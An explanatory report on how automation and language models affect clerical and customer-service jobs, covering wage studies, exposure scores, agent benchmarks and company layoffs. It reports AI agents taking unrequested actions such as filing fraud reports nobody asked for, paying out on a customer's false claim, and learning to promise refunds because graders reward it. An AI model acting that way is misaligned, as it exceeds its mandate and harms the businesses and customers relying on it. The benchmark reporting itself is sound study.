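| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | −5.6% | $50,670 |

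A machine's effect on an occupation depends on more than the number of tasks it removes. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two kinds of clerk who both did a lot of routine work in 1980. By 2018, accounting clerks' wages had risen 39 percent and their numbers had fallen 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages had fallen 13 percent, while their numbers had grown 175 percent.

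They argue that the effect on jobs and pay depends on whether the machine took the easy tasks or the expert ones, meaning those that need specialised knowledge. For example, an accounts office might have ten clerks who can all file invoices and add up columns, of whom only four can also work out why two sets of books disagree. Once software does the filing and adding, the other six have little left to do. Employers now have to recruit from the smaller group who can do the difficult part, so the job pays more and employs fewer people.

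In a stockroom, clerks may count boxes but also do pricing and inventory tracking, which take training. Once handheld scanners and inventory software do the pricing and tracking, anyone who can count and stack boxes can apply, and the larger number of applicants lets employers hire more people at lower pay. The change helps people who could not have done the job before, but hurts the clerks who had spent time learning the harder tasks.

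Both sets of tasks are routine, but a routine task can still be the most expert part of a low-paid job. The same task can also be expert in one job and inexpert in another. In Autor and Thompson's example, proofreading is a sideline for a professor but a skill that an editorial assistant is paid for.

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) studied 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They judged how expert a task was by the vocabulary in its description, assuming that specialised words indicate specialised knowledge. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by about 18 percent and employment tended to fall. They separate this from the effect of losing tasks, which reduces both wages and employment. A machine usually changes the expertise required and removes tasks at the same time. Typists lost so much of their work that there was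 little expertise left for an employer to pay for.

These wage figures are averages for whole occupations, though, and the people in those occupations changed. If the least skilled accounting clerks leave, average pay rises even if nobody who stays gets a raise, and the average doesn't show how those who left are doing. Warehousing also boomed with online shopping, so employers would have wanted more inventory clerks even if the job had become no harder. The comparison is therefore better evidence that pay and employment can move in opposite directions than of how much of each change the software caused.

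When dial exchanges took over the simple calls, telephone operators, like accounting clerks, were left with the work that needed experience. The share of the industry's operators who were young women of the kind AT&T had mostly hired fell from 69 percent in 1920 to 28 percent in 1940. Removing easy tasks can protect experienced workers while eliminating the jobs in which newcomers would have gained experience.

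### From the middle to the two ends, and then to the top

Across the whole economy, computers reduced the share of jobs in the middle of the pay scale. Maarten Goos and Alan Manning found in 2007 that the best-paid and worst-paid occupations in Britain had grown as a share of employment since the 1970s, while middle-paid ones, including clerical work, had shrunk. Economists call this job polarisation. David Autor and David Dorn reported a similar pattern for the United States between 1980 and 2005. Comparing local labour markets, they found that places that started with more routine work adopted computers faster, and more of their less educated workers moved into low-paid services such as cleaning, food service and personal care.

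The tasks computers could do help explain this pattern. In the 1980s, computers could keep accounts and sort files, but they could not clean hotel rooms or argue cases in court. Much of the work they could do was in middle-wage office and factory jobs.

Broad statistics can hide these losses. Bessen found that office jobs overall grew faster than the labour force between 1982 and 2012, even as particular clerical jobs shrank. Pay rose much faster for the top tenth of office workers than for the median office worker. He took this as a sign that employers valued computer-related skills that the average worker had found hard to learn.

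Polarisation has since given way to growth mainly in well-paid jobs. David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers found in 2025 that both low-paid and middle-paid occupations had been shrinking as a share of employment in the United States, while well-paid ones grew. Low-paid service work had stopped expanding. A clerk without a degree is therefore worse placed than in the 1990s, when service jobs might have meant a pay cut but were growing in number. Many of the jobs now growing fastest would require her to study for years first.

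### How many moved up and how many moved down

Occupational totals do not show where individual clerks went, and the best evidence comes from the study of telephone operators. Of all the women in Feigenbaum and Gross's comparison who were still working after ten years, 22 percent had moved to an occupation in a lower tenth of the pay ranking. A new exchange raised an operator's chance of such a move by about 10 percentage points. In cities that got a new exchange, perhaps a third of the operators who still had jobs had therefore moved down, though some would have done so anyway. The ranking uses each occupation's typical earnings, so it misses anyone who kept the same kind of job at lower pay.

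A government survey from the time, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later the telephone company had taken back 18 of them and other employers had hired 33, including ten in shops, eight in clerical jobs and seven on the private switchboards of other firms. The remaining 27 were in neither group. Many of the women had spent time unemployed, and many earned less afterwards.

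Kiernan used career histories in *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* and found that only 4 percent of bank tellers move into better-paid occupations such as loan officer. The figure covers tellers in general, including those who left by choice, so it indicates how open the route upwards is but does not measure what happened to displaced tellers. Promotion within three years is common, at 64 percent, but often means becoming a senior teller. Most of the occupations that tellers commonly move into usually require a degree, which 83 percent of tellers do not have.

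These figures suggest that moving up was the exception for tellers, and that automation pushed a substantial minority of operators into worse-paid work or out of work, though they are not a national count of how many displaced clerks moved up or down. Pay has also fallen in the better jobs that banks created as they cut teller posts. Kiernan reports that "relationship bankers" and "universal bankers", who advise customers and sell loans as well as handling transactions, earned nearly $70,000 a year when the roles appeared in the early 2010s, and that their median pay is now about $52,000.

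## Why earlier software needed explicit rules and language models do not

Twentieth-century office software could do only what a programmer had spelled out. To calculate a clerk's overtime, payroll software needed instructions on when overtime began, what rate applied and how to treat public holidays. People kept doing the many tasks whose steps nobody could write down.

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) used this limit to develop a theory of which work computers would take over. They compared the computer to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following holes in punched cards. Computers were far faster and cheaper, but they still followed stored instructions that specified in advance what to do in every case.

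The theory divides tasks by whether a machine can do them by following explicit rules, and by whether they are manual or mental.

| | Routine | Not routine |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Keeping records. Computers replace workers. | Legal writing. Computers make workers more productive. |
| Manual | Repetitive assembly. Machines replace workers. | Cleaning a building. Computers have little effect. |

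People can do some tasks easily without being able to state the rules they follow. Most adults can read a scrawled amount on a cheque, but in 2003 nobody could write a program that did it reliably, because nobody knew exactly how people do it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had described the problem in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell." His examples included driving, which nobody can learn just by studying the theory of the motor car.

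Employers could sometimes get around the problem by changing the task. A cash machine couldn't check a signature, but a card and a PIN made the signature unnecessary. An online returns form similarly makes customers pick a reason from a menu. A rule-based program can act on "arrived damaged" but not on a long written complaint, so customers whose problem isn't on the menu still need a person.

To test the theory, Autor and colleagues matched official job descriptions with American employment from 1960 to 1998. They measured each kind of task in percentiles of its 1960 distribution, so every average started at 50. Routine mental work rose to about 53 in 1970 and fell to 44 by 1998, while nonroutine work with other people rose to 62. The shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest, and it barely appeared in the 1960s, before most offices had computers. The theory doesn't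 explain why nonroutine manual work fell to 41, since computers were supposed to have little effect on it.

Their model also shows why educated workers gained. It treats output as

*Q* = (*R* + *C*)^(1−*β*) × *N*^*β*

where *R* is routine work by people, *C* is routine work by computers, *N* is nonroutine work, and *β* (between 0 and 1) is the weight of nonroutine work in production. Because *R* and *C* simply add up, no employer will pay a person more for routine work than a computer charges for the same amount. As computing gets cheaper, firms use more of it, and each hour of nonroutine work becomes more valuable because there is more routine work to build on. With *β* at 0.5, halving the price of computing halves the pay for a unit of routine work and doubles the pay for a unit of nonroutine work.

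A clerk who could do some of both therefore had good reason to switch. But this result holds only if computers can't do *N*. If a machine could do that work as well as people, its price would cap their pay too.

The economists said only that the limit held "at present". They noted that neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, were under development but had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Speech recognition at the time could recognize words and short phrases but could handle only very simple conversation.

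### How a language model learns without written rules

People who can't state a rule still leave examples of applying it. No support agent could list everything that makes an apology sound sincere, but agents have written millions of apologies. Language models learn from such examples in three stages.

A language model is first trained on text, which developers break into tokens (words or parts of words). The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a training text says "The mug arrived broken, so we have sent you a full", followed by "refund". If the model gave "refund" a probability of 20 percent, its error is −ln(0.2), or 1.61. The training program then adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If later training raises the probability to 50 percent, the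 error falls to 0.69.

The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Spelling, grammar and any patterns in how companies respond to broken mugs all help the model predict the next word. Nobody has to identify these patterns or write them down.

A model with only this training continues text and doesn't reliably follow requests. Given a customer's complaint, it might write a second complaint, since complaints often appear together on review sites. In the second stage, developers therefore train it on example instructions and good responses to them. They also have people compare pairs of responses, and adjust the model to make the kind people prefer more likely. When software can check the result, such as by running tests on a program, the model makes many attempts and training reinforces the ones that succeed (reinforcement learning).

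This second stage matters for Polanyi's problem because it needs only a grader, human or machine, that can recognise a good result. A manager who couldn't explain how to write a good apology can usually tell which of two apologies is better. But the model learns whatever the grader rewards, so if customers do the grading, it may learn to promise refunds that the shop doesn't owe.

Third, developers connect the model to tools. The model writes a command in an agreed format, such as a request for order 4471. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model then writes another command or a reply. The old rule-based programs still add up refunds and can block any payment above a set limit, but a customer no longer has to fit a complaint into a menu before the software can deal with it.

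These additions changed the technology quickly. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) noted in *Generative AI and Jobs*, the full report on the ILO's global index, that in 2023 people saw language models mainly as advanced text generators. By early 2025 the models could also process images and sound, and had begun to carry out multi-step tasks in other software.

This kind of training can capture only the tacit knowledge that leaves a record. A plumber's feel for when a joint is tight enough leaves much less in writing than a lawyer's judgement about a contract. Language models have therefore advanced furthest in nonroutine mental work, which used to be the safest of the four categories.

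### A refund and an insurance claim

The same four steps make up much of both clerical and professional work. In this invented example, one customer wants a refund for a $15 mug and another claims $18,000 from an insurer for a flooded kitchen.

| Step | Broken mug | Flooded kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Read the record | An order, an email and a photo | The policy, the claim form, a plumber's report, 40 photos and earlier claims |
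| Apply the policy | Refund damaged goods reported within 30 days | Pay for sudden leaks but not for slow seepage |
| Write a reply | A short apology | A letter giving the decision, the reasons and the right to appeal |
| Update the system | Mark the order as refunded and return $15 | Record the decision and authorise payment |

A model that can do the first job has most of the abilities it needs for the second, because both consist largely of reading, deciding and writing. The insurance claim needs more of each. The plumber reports that a pipe burst, but some of the photos show old stains under the sink. The model has to notice this conflict among many documents and work out what it means under the policy. It may also find that the documents can't settle the question, in which case somebody has to inspect the kitchen.

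Mistakes are also more serious. A shop can afford to refund a few mugs by mistake, but an insurer that wrongly refuses to pay $18,000 may face a lawsuit, and a regulator or court may want a named person to answer for the decision. It could also take a year to settle who was right about the stains, which leaves developers with fewer graded outcomes to train on than they get from software tests. Legal review of a contract has similar problems, because a missing clause may do no harm until the parties have a dispute.

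### What an answer costs

The price of a model's answer depends mainly on how much text the model processes and which model is used, not on the wage of the person who would otherwise have written the answer. Suppose a provider charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Handling the refund would cost less than 2 cents if it took 3,000 tokens of reading and 500 of writing. Handling the insurance claim would cost 27 cents if it took 60,000 tokens of reading and 6,000 of writing.

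Suppose a support agent on $24 an hour would spend ten minutes on the mug refund, at a cost of $4, and a claims specialist on $50 an hour would spend three hours on the kitchen claim, at a cost of $150. Automating the refund saves just under $4, while automating the claim saves about $125 even if the specialist still spends half an hour checking the result.

These prices are invented, and they leave out the costs of connecting the model to the company's systems and of mistakes that checking misses. Both costs are likely to be higher for insurance claims. Still, the specialist's pay partly reflects years of training that few people have, and an employer using a model doesn't pay for those years again with each claim. The bigger saving also allows a larger productivity effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, because it leaves more money to spend elsewhere.

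With older software, somebody had to write a program for each task. That was worth the cost for a bank's millions of identical withdrawals, but rarely for a job that came up twice a week in one department. Developers of language models spread the cost of training across every task the model can do, so small and varied tasks become worth automating too.

### How researchers score exposure

For an early measure of exposure, first released in 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked machine-learning experts which occupations computers could automate. According to the ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), experts at the time assumed that most creative, social and nonroutine mental tasks would stay out of reach. Low-paid jobs therefore looked most at risk, with a correlation of −0.56 between an occupation's score and its wage (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none). Most newer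 measures correlate positively with wages.

Much current work starts from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues introduced the scale of 1, 0.5 and 0 that Anthropic later used. Tasks that need extra software or depend on interpreting images get 0.5. The researchers used the language model GPT-4 to rate the tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Gmyrek and colleagues report that its ratings closely matched those of 70 AI experts.

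That half credit greatly affects how many workers count as exposed. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) counted American workers in occupations that score above 0.5 on the 2023 ratings. They found 36.2 million with half credit for tasks that need extra software, 5.5 million with no credit, and 74.1 million with full credit. They point out that no data can settle which figure is right, because the choice is about how much unbuilt software should count today.

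They also re-rated all 18,796 O*NET tasks with seven newer models, which could draw on recent news and research about AI. Their count varies less, from 13.9 million to 48.7 million, because the newer models rated more tasks as ones AI could speed up directly and fewer as ones that needed software that didn't yet exist. In a version they adjusted to fit actual use of Claude, some occupations' scores changed a lot, with paralegals rising from 0.53 to 0.86 and court reporters falling from 0.96 to 0.21. These changes may partly reflect who uses Claude.

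To build the ILO's index, Gmyrek and colleagues asked 1,640 employed people in Poland how far AI could automate tasks in their field, had experts correct a sample of the answers, and used a language model to extend the results to occupations worldwide. The scores run from 0 to 1. The spread in the table is the standard deviation, which is small when AI affects all of an occupation's tasks to a similar degree.

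| Occupation | Average score | Spread across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry clerks | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Accounting and bookkeeping clerks | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Financial analysts | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Contact centre information clerks | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Applications programmers | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Valuers and loss assessors | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Lawyers | 0.36 | 0.09 |

An occupation is in the most exposed group if its average score is at least 0.6 and its average minus its spread is at least 0.5. Eight of the 13 occupations in this group are clerical, and the others include financial analysts, loan officers and web developers. Loss assessors, who do work like the review of the flooded kitchen, have a lower average than contact centre clerks and a much wider spread, as expected for a job that mixes paperwork with site visits.

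Clerical scores fell slightly from the ILO's 2023 index because two years of experience had shown that scheduling and note-taking still needed more human effort than the first ratings reflected. Scores for software and finance jobs rose. The updated index gives every task in an occupation equal weight, even if one takes five minutes a week and another takes most of the day. It is also based on the technology at the start of 2025, before much of the later progress in AI agents, so the low score for lawyers in particular may be out of date.

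### Feasible tasks and actual use

Observed exposure avoids some of this guesswork by counting what people use AI for. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, March 2026) introduced Anthropic's version of the measure. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*, computer programmers have the highest score (74.5 percent), ahead of customer service representatives (70.1 percent) and data entry keyers (67.1 percent). The top three thus include a professional occupation that usually requires a degree and two occupations that usually don't.

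Programmers may rank first partly because they use Claude heavily. The ranking also depends partly on Eloundou's 2023 ratings. Mouchel and colleagues count a task only if it appears at least 100 times in the data and scored 0.5 or more in those ratings, so a task the ratings missed is excluded however often people use Claude for it.

Actual use of AI is still far below what seems feasible. Anthropic estimated that 90 percent of office and administrative tasks are feasible for AI, nearly as high a share as in computing. But 30 percent of American workers, including cooks and motorcycle mechanics, are in occupations where Claude use was too rare to register.

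In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had a language model simulate a worker doing each O*NET task with a chatbot, and recorded how long each step took with and without it. Chatbots could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47 percent of occupations, but people made little use of Claude for 79 percent of the tasks with large potential savings. Apart from chatbots' own limits, such as being unable to handle physical objects, the main obstacles to using them were privacy and companies' closed computer systems.

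A company can give a model access to its own systems, as the shop does for refunds, so use can grow quickly even if the models improve more slowly. But a language model estimated these time savings, and real workers may save less.

### The pay and education of exposed workers

Exposed workers are well paid on average. Anthropic used survey data from just before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to compare the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure with the 30 percent who had none. The exposed group earned 47 percent more, and 17.4 percent of them had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed group.

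*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compared seven measures of exposure to AI. Their scores differed markedly, but on every measure released since 2020, scores tend to rise with salary. Using the 2023 ratings, Mouchel and colleagues found an average exposure of 0.50 for the best-paid fifth of workers and 0.18 for the worst-paid fifth.

Average exposure to AI rises with pay, largely because so many of the lowest-paid jobs, such as cleaning and cooking, are physical. Clerical workers are an exception, because they are highly exposed but earn less than the typical worker. For an office clerk, the jobs with little exposure are often manual, and many of the better-paid office jobs are exposed too.

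### Why exposure is not a forecast of job loss

An employer can't tell from an exposure score whether to cut staff, take on more customers or let people spend longer on difficult cases. The ILO brief warns against using these scores to forecast job losses because they leave out wages, the cost of adopting AI, and the extra demand that lower prices can create.

Averages can also mislead. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) notes that two occupations with the same average exposure may fare differently if the tasks in one of them depend on each other. Suppose AI halves the time an insurer needs for paperwork, but every large claim still has to wait for an inspector. The insurer can't settle more of those claims until it hires more inspectors.

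Some jobs are at greater risk than their exposure score suggests. The ILO brief gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who lost their work when offices bought computers, even though no machine took over typewriter repair. Workers in jobs with low exposure may also face more competition from people leaving exposed ones. If firms need fewer accountants, for example, some accountants will apply for jobs in auditing or compliance.

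The scores also go out of date quickly. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that they describe the technology at one point in time and need regular updates, yet researchers were still using the 2023 ratings three years later.

Anthropic's own checks have so far found only a loose link between exposure and jobs. Official projections of an occupation's growth to 2034 are 0.6 points lower for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, but there is no such link using the 2023 ratings alone. This only compares one estimate of the future with another, and Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. They also cite an earlier attempt to identify vulnerable work, which rated about a quarter of American jobs as easy to move abroad. Ten years later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment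 growth.

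## How AI does customer service and clerical work, and what has happened to those jobs

Customer service representatives rank second in Anthropic's measure of observed exposure to AI. Researchers have built detailed tests of how well AI agents do the job, but most use simulated customers and an imaginary company, so mistakes don't cost anyone money.

### From the first message to the handover

One of these tests, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), gave AI agents 97 tasks at an invented bank, with a second language model playing the customer. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a card payment and also asks for a higher credit limit. The test belongs to the tau-bench family from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. As in the earlier *τ²-Bench* (2025), the agent either writes to the customer or runs a command in the company's software on each turn, then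 reads what comes back.

The agent first has to verify the customer's identity by asking for personal details and checking them against the bank's records. Phone agents often fail at this step. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* describes tests in which simulated callers have accents and call from noisy cafés on poor connections. If the agent mishears one letter of a name or email address, it can't open the account, and the rest of the call fails too.

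Next the agent needs the bank's rules, which are spread across 698 internal documents. It writes a search query, and in the most common set-up, software returns the ten documents that match best. A typical task requires information from about 19 documents. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, the weakest models search once at the start and work with whatever they find, while the strongest search again whenever the customer brings up something new.

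Poor searching and unfounded guesses accounted for about 23 percent of the failures that Shi and colleagues analysed. In one task, the customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus. Many AI agents assume this means credit cards and never check the other accounts. In about 14.5 percent of failures, the agent misjudges how products interact. For example, it recommends a savings account because a credit card raises its interest rate, even though another account pays more without the card.

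The agent then has to act on the requests in the right order. The bank automatically rejects a higher credit limit while a dispute is open, so an agent that handles the two requests in the order the customer made them files the dispute first and blocks the increase. Mistakes in the order of steps caused about 5 percent of failures. In another 4 percent, the agent relied on something it should have checked. For example, one customer claims that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money, and many agents pay it out even though the bank's system has just shown them that a dispute is under review.

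Some models also do too much. They replace a lost card, as the customer asked, and then file a fraud report that nobody requested.

In regulated industries, what an AI agent tells a customer can matter as much as what it does. For example, an American bank that requires written confirmation of a wrong transaction reported by phone must say so during the call and give the address to send it to. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and three other regulated services, and checked the conversation as well as the final records. The agents reached the right result in 69 percent of runs, but they did so while also giving the required notices, obtaining consent and following the prescribed procedure in only 14 percent.

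The seven models tested did not include the newest ones. A language model did part of the grading, and in a sample of 120 runs its verdicts matched a human expert's 88 percent of the time. An agent could also fail the test without breaking the law. But a company that looked only at whether the agent had resolved the case would have approved hundreds of runs with procedural faults.

If necessary, the agent's last step is to hand the case to a person. This is the only correct action in 34 of the 132 customer-service cases in *PersonaChatBench* (2026), but researchers chose those cases for testing, so the share doesn't show how often handovers are needed in real call centres. Some handovers are easy to program, such as those that depend on a spending limit. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) caps goodwill payments at $200 a case, roughly what frontline staff may approve.

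It's harder to recognise when a customer is lying or when their problem has become an emergency. Sierra found that when customers grew frustrated, GPT-5.5 looked up the bank's rules on transferring them to a person, while weaker models carried on with their original plan. But the bank test mainly measures how well agents help ordinary customers, not how well they resist fraud. *FraudBench* (2026) adds callers who are trying to commit fraud, and an agent may succeed by refusing to help them or by calling in a person.

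### How often the agents succeed

In the bank test, a task counts as complete only if the bank's records end up exactly as they should. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5 percent of tasks. Finding documents was only part of the difficulty, since the best score was still about 40 percent when the agents were given exactly the documents they needed.

Scores have since doubled. Sierra's later update put GPT-5.5 at 37.4 percent, and the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, now lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3 percent, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis ran the test itself, so some of the latest rise may come from differences in set-up. Leading models were already scoring above 80 percent on the older tau-bench tests, which cover airlines, online shops and phone companies and need far less searching.

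Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. The bank tasks take an average of 9.5 commands. An agent that got each step right 93 percent of the time would complete about half of its ten-step tasks, assuming its mistakes were independent. To complete 90 percent, it would have to get each step right 99 percent of the time.

The mistakes are concentrated in certain tasks, though. Sierra ran each task four times, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on all four attempts in 20.6 percent of tasks. If all tasks had been equally hard and the mistakes random, that figure would have been about 2 percent (0.374 to the fourth power). The model evidently handles some tasks reliably and fails others almost every time. An employer that can tell in advance which kinds of request the model handles reliably can give those to software and the rest to people.

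Phone agents have improved even faster. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, the best system, Phonic 1.1, completes 82.8 percent of tasks, compared with 30.4 percent for the model OpenAI released in August 2025. These scores don't mean that agents are better on the phone than in writing. Sierra's *τ-voice* explains that the original phone test reused tasks from the older, easier written tests, on which the best text models scored about 85 percent.

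All these scores depend on the quality of the tests, which have had faults. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks, because the others had problems such as ambiguous descriptions, or answer keys that were wrong or contradicted the airline's policy. *J-tau* (2026) reports that even revised versions of tau-bench contained tasks no agent could solve, and that the method of combining scores overstated some models' performance. Sierra has since corrected many of the older tasks.

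The simulated customers are another weakness. Shi and colleagues found serious errors by the simulated customer in only 4 of 194 conversations, but they checked whether it made a task unfairly hard, not whether it behaved like a real person. They acknowledge that their customers lack the slang, bad grammar and vagueness of real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. The rankings also compare models only with each other, whereas an employer would want to know how often a trained human agent gets the same cases right.

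### Forms, claims and bookings

Other clerical work uses many of the same steps. To enter a supplier's invoice, a model reads the scanned page, picks out the supplier, date and amounts, and writes them into an accounting system. Because a misread digit looks like any other, ordinary software checks that the lines add up to the total and that the supplier exists. Clerks handle the invoices that fail these checks.

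Banks have also started using AI agents for back-office queries. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) gives the example of a fund manager in Hong Kong who emails the American bank BNY at 2 a.m. New York time about a transfer that hasn't gone through. An agent can read the email and find the records while the New York office is closed. However, BNY and the Singaporean bank DBS both restrict what their agents may do.

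Handling insurance claims also requires following steps in a set order. Yu and colleagues ran 140 insurance tests (20 tasks with each of the seven models). In 47 tests, the agent reached the right result but broke the same rule about the order of steps. An insurer could prevent some of these errors by building the order into its software, so that the agent can't take the third step before the second.

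Bookings are closer to ordinary customer service. LiveKit, which sells tools for building phone agents, tests models as hotel receptionists in 100 scenarios that include bookings, cancellations, billing questions and difficult callers. In August 2026 it recommended Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small and cheap model that passed 82 percent of the scenarios. This is a vendor's own test, and a hotel that mishandled nearly one call in five would soon get complaints. Still, a cheap model can already do much of a receptionist's telephone work.

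### From helping beginners to replacing them

Long before AI agents could handle a whole request, companies used language models to suggest replies to their human staff. The best-known study of this, published in 2025 by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, uses data from 2020 and 2021. The company they studied gave its staff the AI assistant in stages, so they could compare staff who had it with those still waiting for it.

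*Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that an early version of the study covered 5,179 support agents. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports that agents using the AI assistant resolved about 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained considerably more, while the most skilled gained little. Customers were friendlier and fewer agents quit.

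The agents gave technical support to business customers in long, fairly complex conversations, so the result may not apply to simple queries or to office work in general. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* also cites a 2024 study of eleven occupations in Denmark, in which chatbot users reported saving an average of only 2.8 percent of their working hours.

According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results suggest that the assistant spread the best agents' habits to everyone else. A beginner who sees a suggested reply gets some of the benefit of experience without having it. That would also explain why the best agents gained so little. *Generative AI in Action* also describes a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where AI may even have disrupted the top performers' work.

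This help can make it easier to replace the same beginners. When software supplies part of what an experienced agent knows, the company no longer has to pay agents for that knowledge, and more people can do the job. Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks were in a similar position once software did the expert part of their work. The assistant also records which suggestions agents send unchanged and which they correct. The company can use the unchanged replies to identify kinds of requests that may not need a person, and developers can use the corrected ones as examples of better answers. Eventually the company can let the software answer the easy requests by itself, and beginners usually learn on those requests.

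Some jobs can disappear before that. If agents resolve 15 percent more issues per hour and customers raise no more issues than before, the company needs about 13 percent fewer agents (1 ÷ 1.15 is about 0.87). These job losses are not inevitable, since customers may ask for more help once they get it faster. New products also cause problems that no past conversation covers, and somebody has to work out the first answers.

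*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers did. Asking for money is one of the most demanding forms of dealing with people, and such work was expected to be safer from automation than looking up rules. Persuading a willing listener to give is different from calming a customer who has waited two weeks for a refund, but it resembles the work of salespeople and of agents who try to talk customers out of cancelling.

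### What companies announced and what they did

In July 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told an audience at the Federal Reserve that some kinds of job would be "totally, totally gone", with customer support as the main example. Sellers (2026) reports in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* that by May 2026 Altman was "delighted to be wrong" about how quickly and completely AI would displace jobs. Several companies that cut customer service staff early have also changed course.

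Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The figure of 700 was an estimate of workload, not a count of people dismissed. Many of Klarna's agents worked for outside contractors, so any job cuts would have been mainly at those firms. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. The company began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant.

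Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that the company had cut 4,000 customer service roles because "I need less heads". Rogelberg repeats the figure in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*. Salesforce also said it had moved hundreds of support staff to other departments, so not all of these people lost their jobs. The company sells the kind of AI agent it credits with the savings, so it has a reason to publicise them.

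In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The union replied that calls were increasing and that team leaders were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, kept the jobs and admitted it had been wrong to call them redundant.

A survey by Gartner, a research company, suggests that such reversals are fairly common among companies that cut staff. Gibson (2026), in *AI's effect on customer service headcount*, reports that 21 percent of 275 customer service leaders said their organisations had reduced the number of human agents because of AI. Seven percent had rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11 percent planned to do so within 18 months. If all the organisations that rehired had cut staff because of AI, a third of those that made such cuts have already rehired. Gartner's analysts blame companies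 that cut jobs because they expected AI to do the work, before they had evidence that it could.

### Why the job counts disagree

The available figures on customer service and clerical jobs seem to contradict each other.

| Source | Who is counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revelio Labs | Call-centre workers worldwide | 5.3% below the December 2023 peak |
| Gartner survey | 275 customer service leaders | 21% cut staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7% in 18 months |
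| Cavell, an analyst firm | Human contact-centre agents worldwide | 15.3 million in 2025, 16.8 million forecast for 2029 |
| Philippine industry association | IT and outsourced office workers in the Philippines | 1.9 million at the end of 2025, 1.96 million forecast for the end of 2026 |
| BLS employer survey | American office and administrative support jobs | 18.5 million in May 2023, 17.75 million in May 2025 |
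| BLS household survey | Americans working in office and administrative support | Up by about 650,000 from 2024 to 2025 |

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, has the longest record of call-centre employment. Between 2009 and mid-2024, the number of call-centre workers never fell from one year to the next. It has since fallen for eight quarters in a row, most steeply in the latest one. The decline began in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread.

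Gartner's figures are closer to Revelio's than they seem, although Gartner's analysts describe the effect of AI as modest. If the surveyed organisations were all the same size, and those that made no cuts because of AI kept their staff numbers steady, total staff would have fallen by 3.5 percent (21 percent of 16.7 percent) in 18 months. Revelio's 5.3 percent decline took about two and a half years.

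Call centres can also shrink without dismissing anyone. If 300 of a centre's 1,000 agents leave in a year and the company replaces only half, it ends the year with 850. In Gartner's survey, 45 percent of leaders reported a hiring freeze, 39 percent were moving agents elsewhere in the business, and only 20 percent were using forced reductions. A leader whose team shrinks this way may not describe it as a cut because of AI. The people affected include applicants who never got the job, and they don't appear in any count of layoffs.

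The Philippine growth is harder to reconcile with Revelio's figures, partly because the two sources cover different workers. According to the economist Torsten Slok, cited by Rogelberg, Philippine call-centre employment nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025. Slok's data come from the country's IT and business process association, whose total also includes computer support and back-office work. Revelio counts only call-centre workers and finds that in middle-income countries their numbers have stalled or fallen since ChatGPT appeared, while other office work has kept growing. The association's total could therefore rise even if call centres had stopped hiring. Revelio's data are also imperfect, because they draw heavily on online career profiles, which not every call-centre worker keeps up to date.

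Offshoring explains some of the difference between countries. When an American company moves a call centre to Manila, jobs in the United States fall and jobs in the Philippines rise. But the worldwide total stays the same, so offshoring alone can't account for the global decline in Revelio's data.

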